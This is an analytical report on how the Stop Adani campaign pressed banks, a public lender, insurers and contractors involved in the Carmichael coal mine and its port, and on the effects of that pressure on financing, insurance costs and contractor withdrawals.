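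On 6 August, a Commonwealth Bank spokesman confirmed that the bank's "advisory role has concluded" and cited client confidentiality for saying no more (Rediff, 2015). Daily Excelsior's *Another blow for Adani in Aus, bank ends adviser role* also reports the bank's explanation that the mandate had ended because Adani was refocusing on its outstanding approvals. According to Firstpost's *End of road?* (2015), Adani said it had ended the mandate itself because of the delays. Market Forces credited months of community pressure and cited a press report that the bank had environmental and financial concerns, but the bank never publicly gave that reason.

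Standard Chartered had come under pressure in London and from the traditional owners. At its annual meeting in May 2015, it told shareholders it would go no further until it was satisfied with the mine's environmental credentials. It also met separately with Greenpeace and representatives of the Wangan and Jagalingou people, according to Environment-People-Law's *Standard Chartered quits controversial Queensland coal mining project*. On 10 August the bank said its own review and the delays to the approvals had led both parties to end its role. Slater (2015) reported for Reuters that the bank would neither advise on the mine nor help finance it. Adani again said it had asked to end the bank's role because of the delays, according to Business Standard.

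Nobody outside these companies can say who ended which contract, and a client and a bank parting on good terms have reason to blame a third party. Still, both sides agreed that the delays mattered, and the most recent delay came from the Mackay Conservation Group's lawsuit. The lawsuit had little effect on the mine's legal position, since the minister approved the mine again ten weeks later. But it had a considerable effect on the mine's financing, because neither bank came back.

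Standard Chartered later adopted a general rule against project finance for new thermal coal mines, but only "standalone, non captive" ones. A captive mine supplies its owner's plant. Adani owns coal-fired power stations and meant to supply them from Carmichael, so it could have argued that the rule didn't apply. The bank's specific decision on Carmichael therefore gave campaigners more assurance than the general rule did.

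### The other three Australian banks

National Australia Bank (NAB) was next, with a statement that named the mine and said the bank was not involved and had "no plans to be involved in any financing" for it. The Conversation dates NAB's decision to September 2015 and ANZ's to December 2016. Market Forces quotes both banks without dates, so the timing rests on The Conversation's later account. ANZ is a doubtful case anyway, because its chief executive's remark was loosely worded.

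The other three big banks apparently would not fund the mine, so campaigners concentrated on Westpac. They protested outside its branches and at its 200th birthday celebrations in April 2017, projected messages onto its buildings and pasted others onto its cash machine screens, according to Eco-Business. Banks fund much of their lending from deposits, and The Conversation suggested that Westpac may have feared losing customers and their savings. A bank this size loses almost nothing when one customer moves an account, but it would find it harder to ignore a large number doing so in front of cameras.

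Westpac published its new climate policy on 28 April 2017. The policy did not name Carmichael, but the mine met neither of its conditions for lending to new thermal coal mines. They had to be in existing coal basins, and their coal had to contain at least 6,300 kilocalories of energy per kilogram. Adani had given a figure of 4,950 for Carmichael's coal. Westpac's chief executive, Brian Hartzer, said that climate change was an economic issue as well as an environmental one. An Adani spokesman said the bank was bowing to activists. The federal resources minister, Matthew Canavan, called Westpac and companies like it "wimps" and urged people to bank with firms that backed Queenslanders.

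Westpac very likely wrote the rule on basins with Carmichael in mind, because it fitted the Galilee so closely. The policy still allowed Westpac to lend to new mines in established coal regions. NAB went further that December, becoming the first of the four banks to rule out financing any new thermal coal mines or extensions.

| Date | Bank | What it left or ruled out | Named project or general rule |
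|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2014 | Deutsche Bank | Port expansion | General rule on World Heritage sites, applied to the port by name |
| 27 October 2014 (made public) | Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase | Port expansion | Commitments on the named port |
| 8 April 2015 | BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole, Société Générale | Galilee coal mines and their infrastructure | Whole basin by name |
| 6 August 2015 | Commonwealth Bank | Advisory role | Named project |
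| 10 August 2015 | Standard Chartered | Advisory role and finance | Named project; general rule later |
| September 2015 (later account) | NAB | Finance for the mine | Named project; general rule in December 2017 |
| December 2016 (later account) | ANZ | Nothing explicit | Neither |
| 28 April 2017 | Westpac | New thermal coal outside existing basins | General rule |
| Late 2017 | Four Chinese banks | The mine | Named project |
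| November 2018 | Two Korean state banks | Mine, railway and port | Named project |

The Conversation wrote that Westpac's decision "may well be the death knell" for Carmichael. That was a reasonable forecast under the usual model of project finance, but it assumed that Adani would not pay for a smaller mine itself.

### China and Korea

With no Australian bank likely to lend, Asian state-owned lenders became more important. They answer mainly to their governments, and Australian protesters had few ways to embarrass them. Yet by the end of 2017, four Chinese banks had denied plans to finance the mine. Industrial and Commercial Bank of China told campaigners that it had not been arranging finance and did not intend to. China Construction Bank said it was neither involved nor considering it, and Bank of China and China Merchants Bank gave similar answers.

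None of the four had a general policy on coal mining at the time, so each was dropping one foreign project while remaining free to finance others. The banks didn't explain why in their replies. They may have disliked the protests, the politics or the mine's prospects after so many others had stayed away. The last reason would mean that the absence of local banks had discouraged them, but nothing they said in public confirms it.

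Korean lenders had a clearer reason to be interested, because Posco E&C held exclusive rights to build the 388 km railway and state banks often finance projects that bring work to their country's firms. In November 2018 Korea Development Bank said it was "no longer reviewing" the project, and Korea Eximbank ruled out support for the mine, railway and port. Korea Development Bank's infrastructure investment arm, Kiamco, also refused and referred to the Wangan and Jagalingou's ancestral lands. But Adani had already abandoned the 388 km railway two months earlier.

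### The public lender

The federal government created NAIF in 2016 to lend A$5 billion for infrastructure in northern Australia. NAIF could accept longer repayment periods and lower interest than a commercial bank. The A$1 billion loan that Adani wanted would have covered only part of the railway's cost, but it would have shown private lenders that the federal government wanted the line built.

The campaign treated the loan as a question of public money, which brought in people who had no objection to coal. The alliance's launch poll had asked about the use of public money. Alan Jones, a conservative radio host in Sydney, denounced the loan as taxpayers funding a private venture, according to The Conversation. NAIF's secrecy made its position worse. Eco-Business reported that NAIF had denied freedom of information requests about conflicts of interest and even its board's meeting schedule.

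The federal government supported the mine, so campaigners had little hope of changing its position. But NAIF's rules barred it from lending to a project if the state government objected in writing. Queensland's Labor premier, Annastacia Palaszczuk, backed the mine and had shown no wish to use this veto.

Palaszczuk changed her position on 3 November 2017, in the first week of a state election campaign during which Stop Adani protesters had been following her from event to event. She announced that a re-elected Labor government would veto the loan. Her partner, Shaun Drabsch, worked for the consultancy PwC and had helped with Adani's application to NAIF, and she said a veto would remove any suggestion of a conflict of interest. Labor won on 25 November, and on 12 December she formally notified the federal government of the veto, which ended the application.

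The stated reason does not fully explain the decision. A premier with a conflict can normally step aside and leave the matter to colleagues, and the work Palaszczuk's partner did for Adani was an odd reason to deny Adani the money. Labor was also defending inner-Brisbane seats against the Greens, who opposed the mine, while trying to hold coal towns further north. Vetoing the loan let Labor appeal to city voters without rejecting the mine itself. It seems likely that the protests made the loan more politically damaging and that the conflict gave Palaszczuk a respectable reason to block it, although she never said so.

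The veto was among the campaign's most valuable results because Adani could not replace NAIF. If a commercial bank refused to lend, Adani could try another at a similar price, but no other public lender in Australia was offering A$1 billion on easy terms. Campaigners also had to persuade only one official with the legal power to stop the loan.

### The State Bank of India

Adani's hopes of a bank loan lasted longest with State Bank of India. In November 2014, during Indian prime minister Narendra Modi's visit to Australia, the bank signed a non-binding memorandum to consider lending up to US$1 billion. No loan followed, but in 2020, when construction was well under way, there were again reports that one was close. Protesters put the amount at A$1 billion. Euromoney's *Banks hit by ‘fraud’ complaint to SEC over Adani SLB coal links* gives the expected loan as US$650 million and says that by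 January 2021 the bank appeared to be the only one still willing to finance the mine.

The Indian government owns most of the bank, and its customers are overwhelmingly Indian, so branch protests in Australia could put little pressure on it. Campaigners also protested at its London office, and in November 2020 two of them carried signs about the loan onto the pitch at the Sydney Cricket Ground during a match between Australia and India. The bank's own investors were more promising targets.

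State Bank of India had sold foreign investors green bonds, whose proceeds must go to environmental projects. Fund managers who buy such bonds have usually made environmental promises themselves, and a new loan to a coal mine would put them in an awkward position. In November 2020 Amundi, a large French fund manager, said it would sell its holding if the bank financed Carmichael. Two months later the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, a small Swedish group that campaigns on climate in bond markets, protested against six banks that were managing a bond sale for State Bank of India.

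This put indirect pressure on the bank through the investors who fund it. Such pressure can work only if the bank values those investors more than it values the client. When one fund manager sells its bonds, the bank keeps the money it has already raised, although the sale can make its next bond more expensive to issue. As far as is publicly known, the loan never closed. By then Adani was paying for construction itself, so it is hard to tell whether the bank backed out or Adani no longer wanted the loan.

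### The port's lenders and bondholders

Campaigners had another chance with the port, because it had existing debts that it needed to refinance as they fell due. A bond is a loan split into tradable pieces, and the issuer usually repays it by selling another. Lenders could therefore refuse to lend again each time a debt matured, long after the terminal had opened.

The port is a much safer borrower than the mine. Its users sign take-or-pay contracts, so they must pay for the capacity they book even if they ship less. About 60% of the terminal's capacity was for metallurgical coal, used to make steel, according to IFR's *Private credit rescues Adani's NQXT*. Lenders who refused it turned down a profitable business that served several miners.

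In March 2020 the terminal tried to sell a bond to international investors, but too few wanted to buy it. The pandemic had disrupted much of the bond market that month, so the failure can't be attributed entirely to the campaign. The rating agency Fitch cut the terminal's rating from BBB- to BB+, which is below investment grade, and many funds won't buy debt rated that low. Another Adani company lent the terminal A$270 million to cover the debts due that year, and the group also funded the next repayment in 2021. S&P, another rating agency, said that the port had been unable to refinance several debts as they came due and had turned to its parent for loans and A$100 million in equity.

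The port adopted the name NQXT in October 2020, but this did not solve the problem. A US$500 million bond fell due in December 2022. NQXT repaid it with its own cash and help from the Adani family and group because it had no other options, according to Outlook Business' *Adani Group In Discussions To Raise $400 Million Debt Against Australian Port*.

Campaigners also pressed firms that serviced Adani's debt. Bank of New York Mellon resigned from its Adani transactions in Australia. Its main business is custody and administration, such as keeping records and passing payments to bondholders, so Adani lost a service rather than a source of money. NQXT still has a security trustee, which holds claims over its assets for the lenders.

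Pressure on other Adani companies achieved less. In September 2021 the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute complained to the American securities regulator about a US$300 million bond from Adani Electricity, a power company in Mumbai. The bond's managers included Barclays, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, JPMorgan and Standard Chartered, all of which had refused to finance Carmichael. The institute argued that the bond documents should have disclosed the mine and the roughly 50 institutions that had distanced themselves from it. Adani's finance chief, Robbie Singh, answered that "there is no such thing as Adani Group", only separate companies with a common shareholder. The term "the Adani Group" appeared 48 times in the bond's offering document. Investors had placed US$2.7 billion of orders for the bond, nine times the amount on offer.

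### Who replaced the banks

NQXT finally found outside money in private credit, loans from investment funds instead of banks. These funds have no branches or retail depositors, and they specialise in borrowers that banks avoid. In April 2024 NQXT borrowed A$450 million at 9.5%. That amount is from North Queensland Export Terminal's own *Financial Statements for FY- 2025-26* (2026). Mining Weekly's *Adani’s Aussie coal port gets A$500m private credit loan* puts it at about A$500 million and names the lenders as two American firms, Farallon Capital Management and King Street Capital Management.

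NQXT's last public bond, of A$329 million, was due in June 2025. S&P warned that it might cut NQXT's rating again if the company had not refinanced at least three months before the due date, according to Outlook Business' *Adani’s Australian Port Secures Loan For Refinancing After Credit Risk Warning*. NQXT met that deadline with about three weeks to spare. King Street and another fund manager, Sona, provided the loan, according to Mining Weekly's *Adani signs A$330m private loan for Australia coal port* (2025). NQXT records it as a A$350 million facility, again at 9.5%, due in February 2031.

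A rate of 9.5% was about five percentage points above the Reserve Bank of Australia's cash rate when NQXT took the first loan. Not all of that gap was due to the campaign. The short seller Hindenburg Research had accused the Adani Group of fraud in January 2023, which the group denied. In November 2024, between the two loans, American prosecutors indicted Gautam Adani over an alleged bribery scheme. Coal companies without Adani's reputation also paid high rates. IFR wrote that the port's 9.5% "seems cheap" compared with what Whitehaven Coal, an Australian miner, had offered lenders. Whitehaven's offer was 6 to 6.5 points above the American benchmark rate, which then stood at more than 5%.

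According to its 2026 accounts, the port earned revenue of A$356.6 million in the year to March and owed A$72.2 million in interest on loans from outside the group. It repaid A$55.1 million of those loans, leaving about A$732 million. Its lenders require a debt service cover ratio above 1.1, which the company expected to meet without difficulty.

The owner is the other large lender. NQXT owed its immediate parent US$566.6 million, not due until 2040, and was charged A$89.8 million in interest on related-party loans during the year. It appears to have left much of that interest unpaid, which a bank would be unlikely to allow. Its total finance payments in cash were only A$78.4 million, and it owed related parties A$297.6 million in accumulated interest. Informist's *Adani Ports completes acquisition of North Queensland Export Terminal* (2025) reported that Adani Ports, a listed company in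 the group, took over the terminal in December 2025 in exchange for new shares. The acquisition included the terminal's debts.

### What dearer money costs

Suppose that a mine has A$2 billion of debt and pays five percentage points more for it than it would have done without a campaign. This is an illustration, not an estimate of Carmichael's finances:

A$2 billion × 5% = A$100 million a year

A$100 million ÷ 10 million tonnes = A$10 a tonne

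Ten million tonnes is close to Carmichael's annual output, which was 11.4 million tonnes in the year to March 2026, according to Argus, a commodity price service. At that rate the extra cost would be A$8.80 a tonne. Australian coal of a higher grade than Carmichael's averaged US$96 a tonne in the following quarter. A mine can absorb an extra A$10 a tonne at such prices, though it might not be able to when coal is cheap.

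The port's real debt is smaller and it handles more coal. Five percentage points of interest on its external loans came to about A$38 million in 2025–26. S&P had expected the terminal to ship 36 million tonnes in 2024–25, so even if campaigners had caused the whole five-point difference, they would have added only about A$1 to the cost of each tonne.

Higher interest rates hurt a mine project more before construction, because they reduce how much it can borrow. Suppose a mine would have A$150 million a year left after running costs, and its lenders require that to be at least 1.5 times its debt payments (the cover ratio). It could then pay up to A$100 million a year. If those payments covered only interest, they would support A$2 billion of debt at 5% but only A$1 billion at 10%. At the higher rate, the owner would have to find the other A$1 billion elsewhere or build a smaller mine.

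## Pressing insurers

A mine owner that cannot borrow can use its own money. Going without insurance is riskier, because one accident can cost more than the owner has set aside and building contracts usually require the parties to be insured. An owner can carry some risks itself, so Market Forces overstates the case when it tells its supporters that Adani cannot operate Carmichael without insurance. Still, at least nine insurers stopped covering Carmichael or said they would stop, and in 2021 the coal industry complained to parliament that insurance had become hard to find.

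### How a mine buys insurance

A large mine needs several policies, which cover different losses:

- Construction cover pays for damage to the works, or for harm they cause, while builders are on site. It often continues for a period afterwards in case defects appear.
- Property cover pays for damaged plant and equipment, and business interruption cover replaces the income lost while the mine is shut.
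- Public liability cover pays outsiders whom the mine injures or whose property it damages.
- Environmental cover pays for cleaning up pollution.
- Directors' and officers' cover pays when somebody sues the people who run the company.

Mines need the same kinds of insurance as other businesses. The Insurance Council of Australia (2026), the industry's trade body, lists liability, property and business interruption cover among the main policies for small businesses. A mine needs much more cover, and each of its contractors needs policies too.

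The mine's owner hires a broker to find insurance. The broker typically agrees terms with a lead insurer, then invites others to take shares on the same terms. Suppose ten insurers each take 10% of the risk and the premium on a policy that covers claims of up to A$100 million. If three leave at renewal and the broker replaces only two, the policy continues, but the owner bears a tenth of every claim. A A$40 million accident would then cost it A$4 million. A campaign therefore has to remove many insurers before the owner is seriously exposed.

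Lloyd's of London specialises in this kind of sharing. Investors there back groups called syndicates, whose managers decide which risks to accept. According to Coal Action Network, a British campaign group, Lloyd's is known for finding cover for risks that other insurers refuse. Business Standard's *Lloyd's insurer Apollo to stop underwriting Adani coal mine from Sep 2021* reported that Lloyd's had more than 90 syndicates and no overall policy on coal in October 2020. Campaigners therefore had to approach the syndicates one at a time.

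Insurers also buy insurance for themselves, called reinsurance. A reinsurer can cover part of one named risk (facultative reinsurance) or part of all the policies an insurer sells in one line of business (treaty reinsurance). AXIS Capital and SCOR ruled out facultative reinsurance for new thermal coal mines, but their published wording does not mention treaties. A reinsurer with a broad treaty may carry a small part of Carmichael's risk without knowing it.

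Insurance gave campaigners more chances than lending did because policies end sooner. The loan that the port took in June 2025 runs until February 2031, and its lenders cannot simply leave before then. An annual policy would come up for renewal five times in that period. If the owner had a 90% chance of finding enough cover each year, its chance of managing it five years running would be

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

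The owner's real odds are probably better than in this illustration, because an insurer that covered the mine last year is more likely than a new insurer to cover it again. Construction policies can also last several years, which gives campaigners fewer chances to press insurers at the stage when a mine is easiest to stop.

### The Marsh invoices

Five insurers had refused to cover Carmichael by December 2018: AXA, SCOR, FM Global, QBE and Suncorp. Business Standard's *Insurance giants say no to Adani Mining's Carmichael project in Australia* reported Adani's response that its insurance was confidential. Campaigners could therefore name the insurers that had refused the mine, but they did not know which had accepted it.

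The campaign pressed Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, which Adani had hired in 2015. Intelligent Insurer (2020) reported in March that the campaign believed Marsh had held a top-level meeting in New York about the mine. Then a Marsh employee, frustrated by the firm's lack of openness about the project, leaked invoices. The Sydney Morning Herald published the story on 11 June, naming Liberty International Underwriters, HDI Global, AXA's subsidiary XL Australia and the reinsurer Aspen Re. By then 16 large insurers had refused to insure the mine, according to the campaign's count in Gangcuangco's *Marsh employee leaks contentious insurance deal documents*.

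The four companies gave different answers:

- Liberty said it had held "a small piece" of the insurance for early construction, which expired in October 2019. It still had to cover defects in that work for another 24 months. It had already told the parties that it would not insure the mine's operation.
- HDI told the trade publication insuranceNEWS that it was "not an insurer" of the project, though some of its Australian customers might be contractors there. It told Market Forces that it had terminated its cover in October 2019 after a review under its new coal policy.
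- AXA said it had no live policy for the mine's assets and would not take one on.
- Aspen would not discuss individual policies but said it was reviewing its appetite for fossil fuels.

HDI's two answers are compatible if "not an insurer" meant "no longer an insurer". But insuranceNEWS reported in *Adani mine* that HDI also said refusing direct cover to projects like Carmichael was one of its fundamental principles. The principle was evidently recent, since HDI had confirmed to Bloomberg that it insured some early site works.

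AXA's denial in June concerned only the mine. In a statement that Market Forces published, AXA said it partly covered the railway under a multi-year policy that would lapse in 2020. AXA was one of the five companies that had been on the refusal list since 2018.

The invoice dates also don't quite match the insurers' statements. According to the Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, the invoices were for policies covering work since November, a month after Liberty and HDI said their cover had ended. Liberty's duty to cover defects might explain this, but HDI mentioned no such duty. InsuranceNEWS had not seen the invoices and said only that they reportedly showed charges for the previous year. The leak is good evidence that these companies had insured work at Carmichael, but weaker evidence of when they stopped.

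### Cancelling a policy and letting it expire

The campaign counted it as a victory whether an insurer cancelled its policy or let it expire, but nearly all the insurers known to have left Carmichael let their policies expire. When an insurer cancels, the owner has to find new cover at short notice. When it lets the policy expire, the owner keeps the cover it paid for and has months to find another insurer.

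| Insurer | What it covered | How its cover ended |
|---|---|---|
| HDI Global | Early site works | Says it terminated the cover in October 2019 |
| Liberty | Part of the early construction | Expired in October 2019 |
| AXA | Part of the railway | Due to lapse in 2020, with no renewal |
| Apollo | A share of one construction liability policy | Due to expire in September 2021, with no renewal |
| Ascot | Not stated | Due to expire in September, probably of 2021, with no renewal |
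| Brit | Works associated with the mine, by its own wording | No plan to renew |
| Tokio Marine Kiln | Not stated | No further cover once existing policies expire |
| Aspen | Not stated | No renewal; refused to give an end date |
| Probitas | The railway, and the mine itself until late 2022 | Mine cover stopped; railway policies left to expire in 2023 |

Only HDI claims to have terminated its cover, and it may not have done so. AIG's cover for site works ended on 30 September 2019, within about a month of Liberty's and HDI's. The three insurers may have shared one set of early construction policies that was due to expire anyway, in which case HDI did not have to end its cover early.

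Apollo's case shows how little a non-renewal may affect the owner. By the time its policy was due to end, the builders had reached the coal and the mine was three months from having its first export cargo ready. The policy covered construction, so it would have been of little use once that work was over. Apollo did more damage by refusing new business when it declined a share in another policy for the port and railway.

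Few insurers on the campaign's list say they turned down a real chance to cover the mine. Beazley says it was offered the risk and declined, and Fidelis says it refused to cover both construction and operation. Fidelis also refused to support insurance that would have protected lenders against non-payment of the project's infrastructure finance. Most others on the list say only that they are not involved and don't intend to be.

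After the leak, the number of refusals rose to 27 in October 2020, 36 by May 2021 and 44 by June 2022, when Market Forces' *World's largest insurance broker cuts ties with Adani Carmichael coal mine* (2022) also counted 28 Lloyd's syndicates. A syndicate's refusal matters more than the average one because Adani was buying cover at Lloyd's. In 2020 a Lloyd's employee confirmed to campaigners that the market was insuring construction of the mine and the railway, according to Market Forces (2021).

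### The coal industry complains to parliament

The best evidence that refusals caused trouble comes from companies that wanted them to stop. In February 2021 the federal resources minister, Keith Pitt, asked parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Trade and Investment Growth to examine how banks, insurers and their regulators were treating exporters (Parliament of Australia, 2021). Pitt had already made up his mind, and told GTR that finance should not play "eco-warrior" (*World's biggest coal exporters cry foul over financing*). The committee's chairman, George Christensen, a Nationals MP from Queensland, had lobbied for the inquiry. He later condemned "thinly veiled corporate wokery" on his website, in *Calling out Corporate Wokery in the Finance sector*.

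The most useful submission came from BMD, the contractor building the railway. Its broker had approached 33 underwriters in Australia, Europe, the United States and Asia for public liability cover. All of them declined, and BMD said they each did so because the client was Bravus or an affiliate. About ten more refused environmental cover. According to the extracts in Market Forces' *Adani contractor unable to find insurance for Carmichael coal work* (2021), the insurer of BMD's directors would no longer pay claims connected with the project and cut its cover almost in half.

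BMD was in breach of its contracts, which required this insurance. It said the breach put at risk progress payments of more than A$20 million a month and its ability to deliver projects employing over 600 people. In 41 years it had not faced "such a large and immediate risk", according to Green Career's *Bravus blacklist outlined*. BMD wanted its clients to take on the risks it could not insure, or governments to provide the cover from public funds.

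Adani said Australian institutions had refused it loans, guarantees, everyday banking and insurance, and that banks had warned its contractors they would get no new loans if they worked for Adani. insuranceNEWS reported in *Adani slams insurers for 'boycotting' coal* that the company accused Australia's three big insurers, IAG, QBE and Suncorp, of following a European divestment push without regard for Australian workers.

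Another miner, New Hope, said its insurance bill had more than doubled in four years, and it blamed activists. Whitehaven said foreign banks kept asking why they should lend when Australian banks would not, which supports the campaign's theory that local refusals discourage foreign lenders. Centennial agreed that Asian banks were "highly unlikely" to fill the gap, according to Engineering News' *Australian coal miners flag finance, insurance difficulties*. Yet Centennial's own figures show that Asian banks supplied half of its debt in 2014 and 98% of a debt facility in 2017, a share worth A$520 million.

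All these companies had an interest in making the harm sound serious. They wanted laws, public insurance or pressure on banks, and they were addressing a sympathetic chairman. New Hope's premiums rose when many industries were paying more for commercial insurance and shareholder lawsuits had made directors' cover expensive in Australia. Activists may have caused part of the rise, but New Hope's total doesn't show how much.

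BMD's account is more credible. BMD gave figures that its broker could contradict, and it had little to gain from telling future clients that it was uninsured and in breach of contract. It also said that the liability underwriters refused because they objected to Adani in particular, while the directors' insurer blamed European and American attitudes to coal in general. Carmichael's notoriety was therefore an obstacle in addition to the industry's retreat from coal. BMD's warning about its income was less convincing, because Adani was the party entitled to withhold the A$20 million, and Adani badly wanted the railway finished.

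### What the banks and regulators answered

Many of the complaints blamed regulators for pushing finance out of coal. Wayne Byres, chair of the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, denied this in his submission. Byres (2021) wrote that APRA's standards generally do not prescribe an institution's products or lines of business, and that its draft guidance on climate risk created no new obligations. He accepted that the rules influence decisions indirectly, since an institution must hold more capital against riskier business. The insurers' trade body put more weight on APRA's role, saying the guidance extended to the climate risks of underwriting fossil fuels, as insuranceNEWS reported in *Inquiry puts pressure on insurers over climate stance*. Together, the two statements suggest that APRA encouraged insurers to think about coal but did not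 order them to drop it.

Westpac said banks would keep cutting their exposure to sectors inconsistent with net zero emissions, because those loans might default. The banks' trade association cited surveys in which only 6% of exporters named access to finance as a concern in 2020. That is a weak reply, because a survey of all exporters provides very little evidence about a handful of coal miners.

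Market Forces called any attempt to force insurers to cover coal an appalling misuse of government power. It also published long extracts from BMD's submission as proof that the campaign was working. Both sides therefore had reasons to present the insurance problem as severe.

### Thirteen recommendations and one reply

The committee reported in December 2021. The Australian Banking Association's *The Prudential Regulation of Investment in Australia's Export Industries* (2021) reproduces its 13 recommendations. These would have affected campaigns like Stop Adani most:

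- The government should work with the resources industry on a "self-funding insurance model" for miners, contractors and suppliers.
- Banks should have to offer at least transactional banking to every law-abiding business.
- New laws might make banks consult shareholders, for perhaps 90 days, before withdrawing funds from an export project.
- The Treasury should review how far activists influence financial institutions.
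- The competition regulator should investigate whether banks and insurers had broken the law on concerted practices, meaning coordination between competitors that falls short of an agreement.

Labor's members dissented, warning that the measures could breach Australia's international commitments on financial regulation. The Greens also dissented. According to insuranceNEWS' *Report proposes 'self-funding' insurance model for export industries*, Senator Dorinda Cox argued that insurance works by pooling risk, so an industry could hardly insure itself against a danger that threatens all of it. She suspected the government would end up subsidising the scheme.

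Adani soon gave her some support. In May 2022 the head of its Australian business, Lucas Dow, asked all parties to back a mutual insurance fund for coal, in which the insured companies would pool their premiums. He said the fund could sustain itself within five years but would need a government drawdown facility to stay solvent until then. Australian Mining's *Call for more protection for coal industry* reported that Dow denied this was a handout, saying the fund would repay any money at commercial rates. But taxpayers would still have carried the risk of a large early claim, which private insurers were refusing to take.

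Labor won the election that month. Its government replied to the committee in May 2024. It noted each of the 13 recommendations and said that, after so much time, a substantive response was "no longer appropriate" (Australian Government, 2024). The inquiry produced a useful record of the industry's difficulties but did little to relieve them.

### How Carmichael stayed insured

Adani and Bravus have said since 2018 that they have the insurance they need, without saying who provides it. At least one insurer at Lloyd's, the Probitas syndicate, still covered Carmichael a year after the mine began exporting, and after 28 syndicates had refused to insure it. In July 2023 the chief executive of the firm managing Probitas wrote to campaigners that it had stopped insuring the mine at the end of 2022 and would stop insuring the railway when its policies expired in the next quarter. Coal Action Network's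 *Lloyd's of London Insurer Probitas Exits Controversial Adani Coal Mine* reports that the letter followed months of protest, including a "die-in" at Probitas's London office.

Smaller firms may have filled other gaps in Adani's insurance. Market Forces says the Australian broking group Austbrokers is helping Adani find cover for the mine and port. It also believes the underwriting agencies Criterion and Epsilon are involved, but publishes no document or admission to support this. An underwriting agency sells policies on behalf of insurers, so campaigners who discover the agency's name may still not know which insurer would pay a claim.

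Adani also appears to have kept some of the risk itself. Market Forces says Adani took on BMD's risk when the contractor could not find cover, which was one of the remedies BMD had proposed. This would reconcile BMD's claim to be uninsured with Bravus' claim that the project had the insurance it required. Adani may also self-insure on a larger scale, but this is unproven because there is no published figure for how much of the mine's own risk it retains.

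Other coal companies were using a similar mixture in 2024. Adam Battista, a broker who arranges cover for them in the United States, Europe, Asia and Australia, said insurance was still available, but insurers added a "moral loading" to the price, excluded more risks and left clients to pay more of each loss. He told insuranceNEWS, in *'Moral challenge' jacks up rates for coal mining sector*, that small suppliers suffered most because big miners could absorb such losses. Battista sells this kind of insurance and wanted the government to help, but his account fits BMD's experience. The campaign may have cost Adani's contractors more, relative to their size, than it cost Adani.

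Research on American coal mines found a larger effect from insurers' policies. *Insurers' Underwriting Policies* (Carradori, von Meyerinck and Sautner, 2026) found that insurers with climate policies reduced their cover of coal mines, though incompletely and unevenly. Other insurers replaced only part of the lost cover, and because the law requires mines to have insurance, the affected mines became more likely to be abandoned. The policies were less common among specialty and unlisted insurers, where an owner like Adani would naturally look for cover. Carmichael also had a parent company willing to carry risks, which many American mines may lack.

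### What outsiders can check

Insurance is harder to trace than lending. The port's accounts give the size and interest rate of its loans, and a bond's offering document names the banks selling it, but an insurance policy normally leaves no public record. So campaigners relied on letters, a leak and anonymous tips, which the companies could often decline to confirm. The broker Willis Towers Watson says it never discusses whether someone is a client.

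The campaign's list can therefore include companies that no longer insure the mine and omit companies that do. Market Forces still names Probitas as a suspected insurer, three years after Probitas said it was leaving. A company that has refused to insure the mine may also cover it indirectly, through a contractor's policy or a reinsurance treaty.

Adani's search for a new broker was just as unclear. Marsh confirmed in June 2022 that it had stopped working for Adani. An anonymous source told the campaign that Adani had appointed Lockton, another large broker, on 29 May. Coal Action Network later wrote that Lockton had only entered talks, then withdrawn under pressure from campaigners and its own staff. Outsiders can't tell whether Marsh's departure interrupted Carmichael's insurance cover.

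### Lloyd's gives insurers more freedom

Lloyd's has become less of an obstacle to coal. In 2020 it said it would phase out cover for thermal coal mines, and from January 2022 it asked syndicates not to take on new thermal coal risks. The request had limited force, since Probitas still had policies for Carmichael's railway 18 months later. In September 2025 the market's new chief executive, Patrick Tiernan, said he would allow insurers "more freedom" over such business and described Lloyd's as apolitical. *Lloyd's Fossil Fuel Reversal Strikes Experts As Political* (Flesch, 2025) quotes a lawyer for insurers who thought more cover was already available to coal companies. *Lloyd's grows fossil fuel premiums* (Sulaiman, 2025) reports that two months later the campaign group Reclaim Finance published an analysis finding that Lloyd's fossil fuel business, including oil and gas as well as coal,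 was still growing.

The change does not release Apollo, Brit or any other insurer from its own promise about Carmichael. But Markel never made one, and Hamilton's published principles do not restrict coal underwriting. If either wanted a share of the mine's next policy, it would now have less reason to expect Lloyd's to object.

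## Pressing contractors, and where the law set limits

Adani needed many more contractors than it did banks or insurers. By early 2021 its mining company had some 230 contracts and its railway company had over 100, according to the Supreme Court of Queensland's *Adani Mining Pty Ltd v Pennings* (2021), a judgment in the companies' lawsuit against the activist Ben Pennings. Protesters could not press all of these contractors. When Adani drafted its claim in 2020, it listed 16 that Pennings' group, Galilee Blockade, had allegedly threatened, and named three companies that had left: Downer, AECOM and Greyhound. Adani wanted damages, so it had no reason to undercount. But it told the court that it could not yet identify companies that the protests had deterred before talks began, and their number is unknown.

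### Why Downer left

Downer, a large Australian engineering and services company, was the most important of the three. In 2014 Adani gave it letters of award, which come before a final contract, to build and operate the mine. The trade publication AJOT valued the deal at A$2 billion.

Galilee Blockade named Downer as a target in January 2015 and later protested at its premises in Brisbane, in Melbourne and on the Sunshine Coast. It filed a resolution on climate change for the company's annual meeting on 2 November 2017. The board opposed the resolution in Downer's *Notice of Annual General Meeting 2017* (2017), and it won 3.27% of the vote. Market Forces' *Downer refuses to shed any light on Chinese involvement in Adani mine* (2017) added abstentions of about 2.5% and presented the total as an achievement, although abstentions are not votes in favour. Downer's chief executive, Grant Fenn,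 told the meeting that the company would go ahead with any project that had state and federal approval.

Less than seven weeks later, on 18 December, the companies said they had agreed to cancel the letters of award. In its release, as quoted in International Mining's *Adani opts to go owner operator with Carmichael* (2017), Downer promised to help Adani until the end of March but gave no reason for the cancellation. Business Standard reported that Adani said it would run the mine itself to keep costs down after Queensland vetoed the public loan. In Firstpost, Adani called the split "simply a change in management structure". Hannam and Smith (2017), in *Fossil Fuel Foes*, wrote that Adani lost its main contractor largely because it lacked government finance.

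Adani gave a different account in court. According to the Queensland Court of Appeal's *Adani Mining Pty Ltd v Pennings* (2020), Adani's evidence was that Downer's mining chief asked for an urgent meeting in November 2017. By this account, he and Downer's group chief executive then told Adani that Downer was withdrawing because continuous protests were affecting its business and offices.

This is the only detailed account of Downer's reasons, but it comes from an affidavit by Christopher Wilson, a solicitor for Adani, which does not list him as attending the meeting. Adani also had a motive to blame protesters in 2020, when it was preparing to sue one, just as it had a motive in 2017 to present the split as its own choice.

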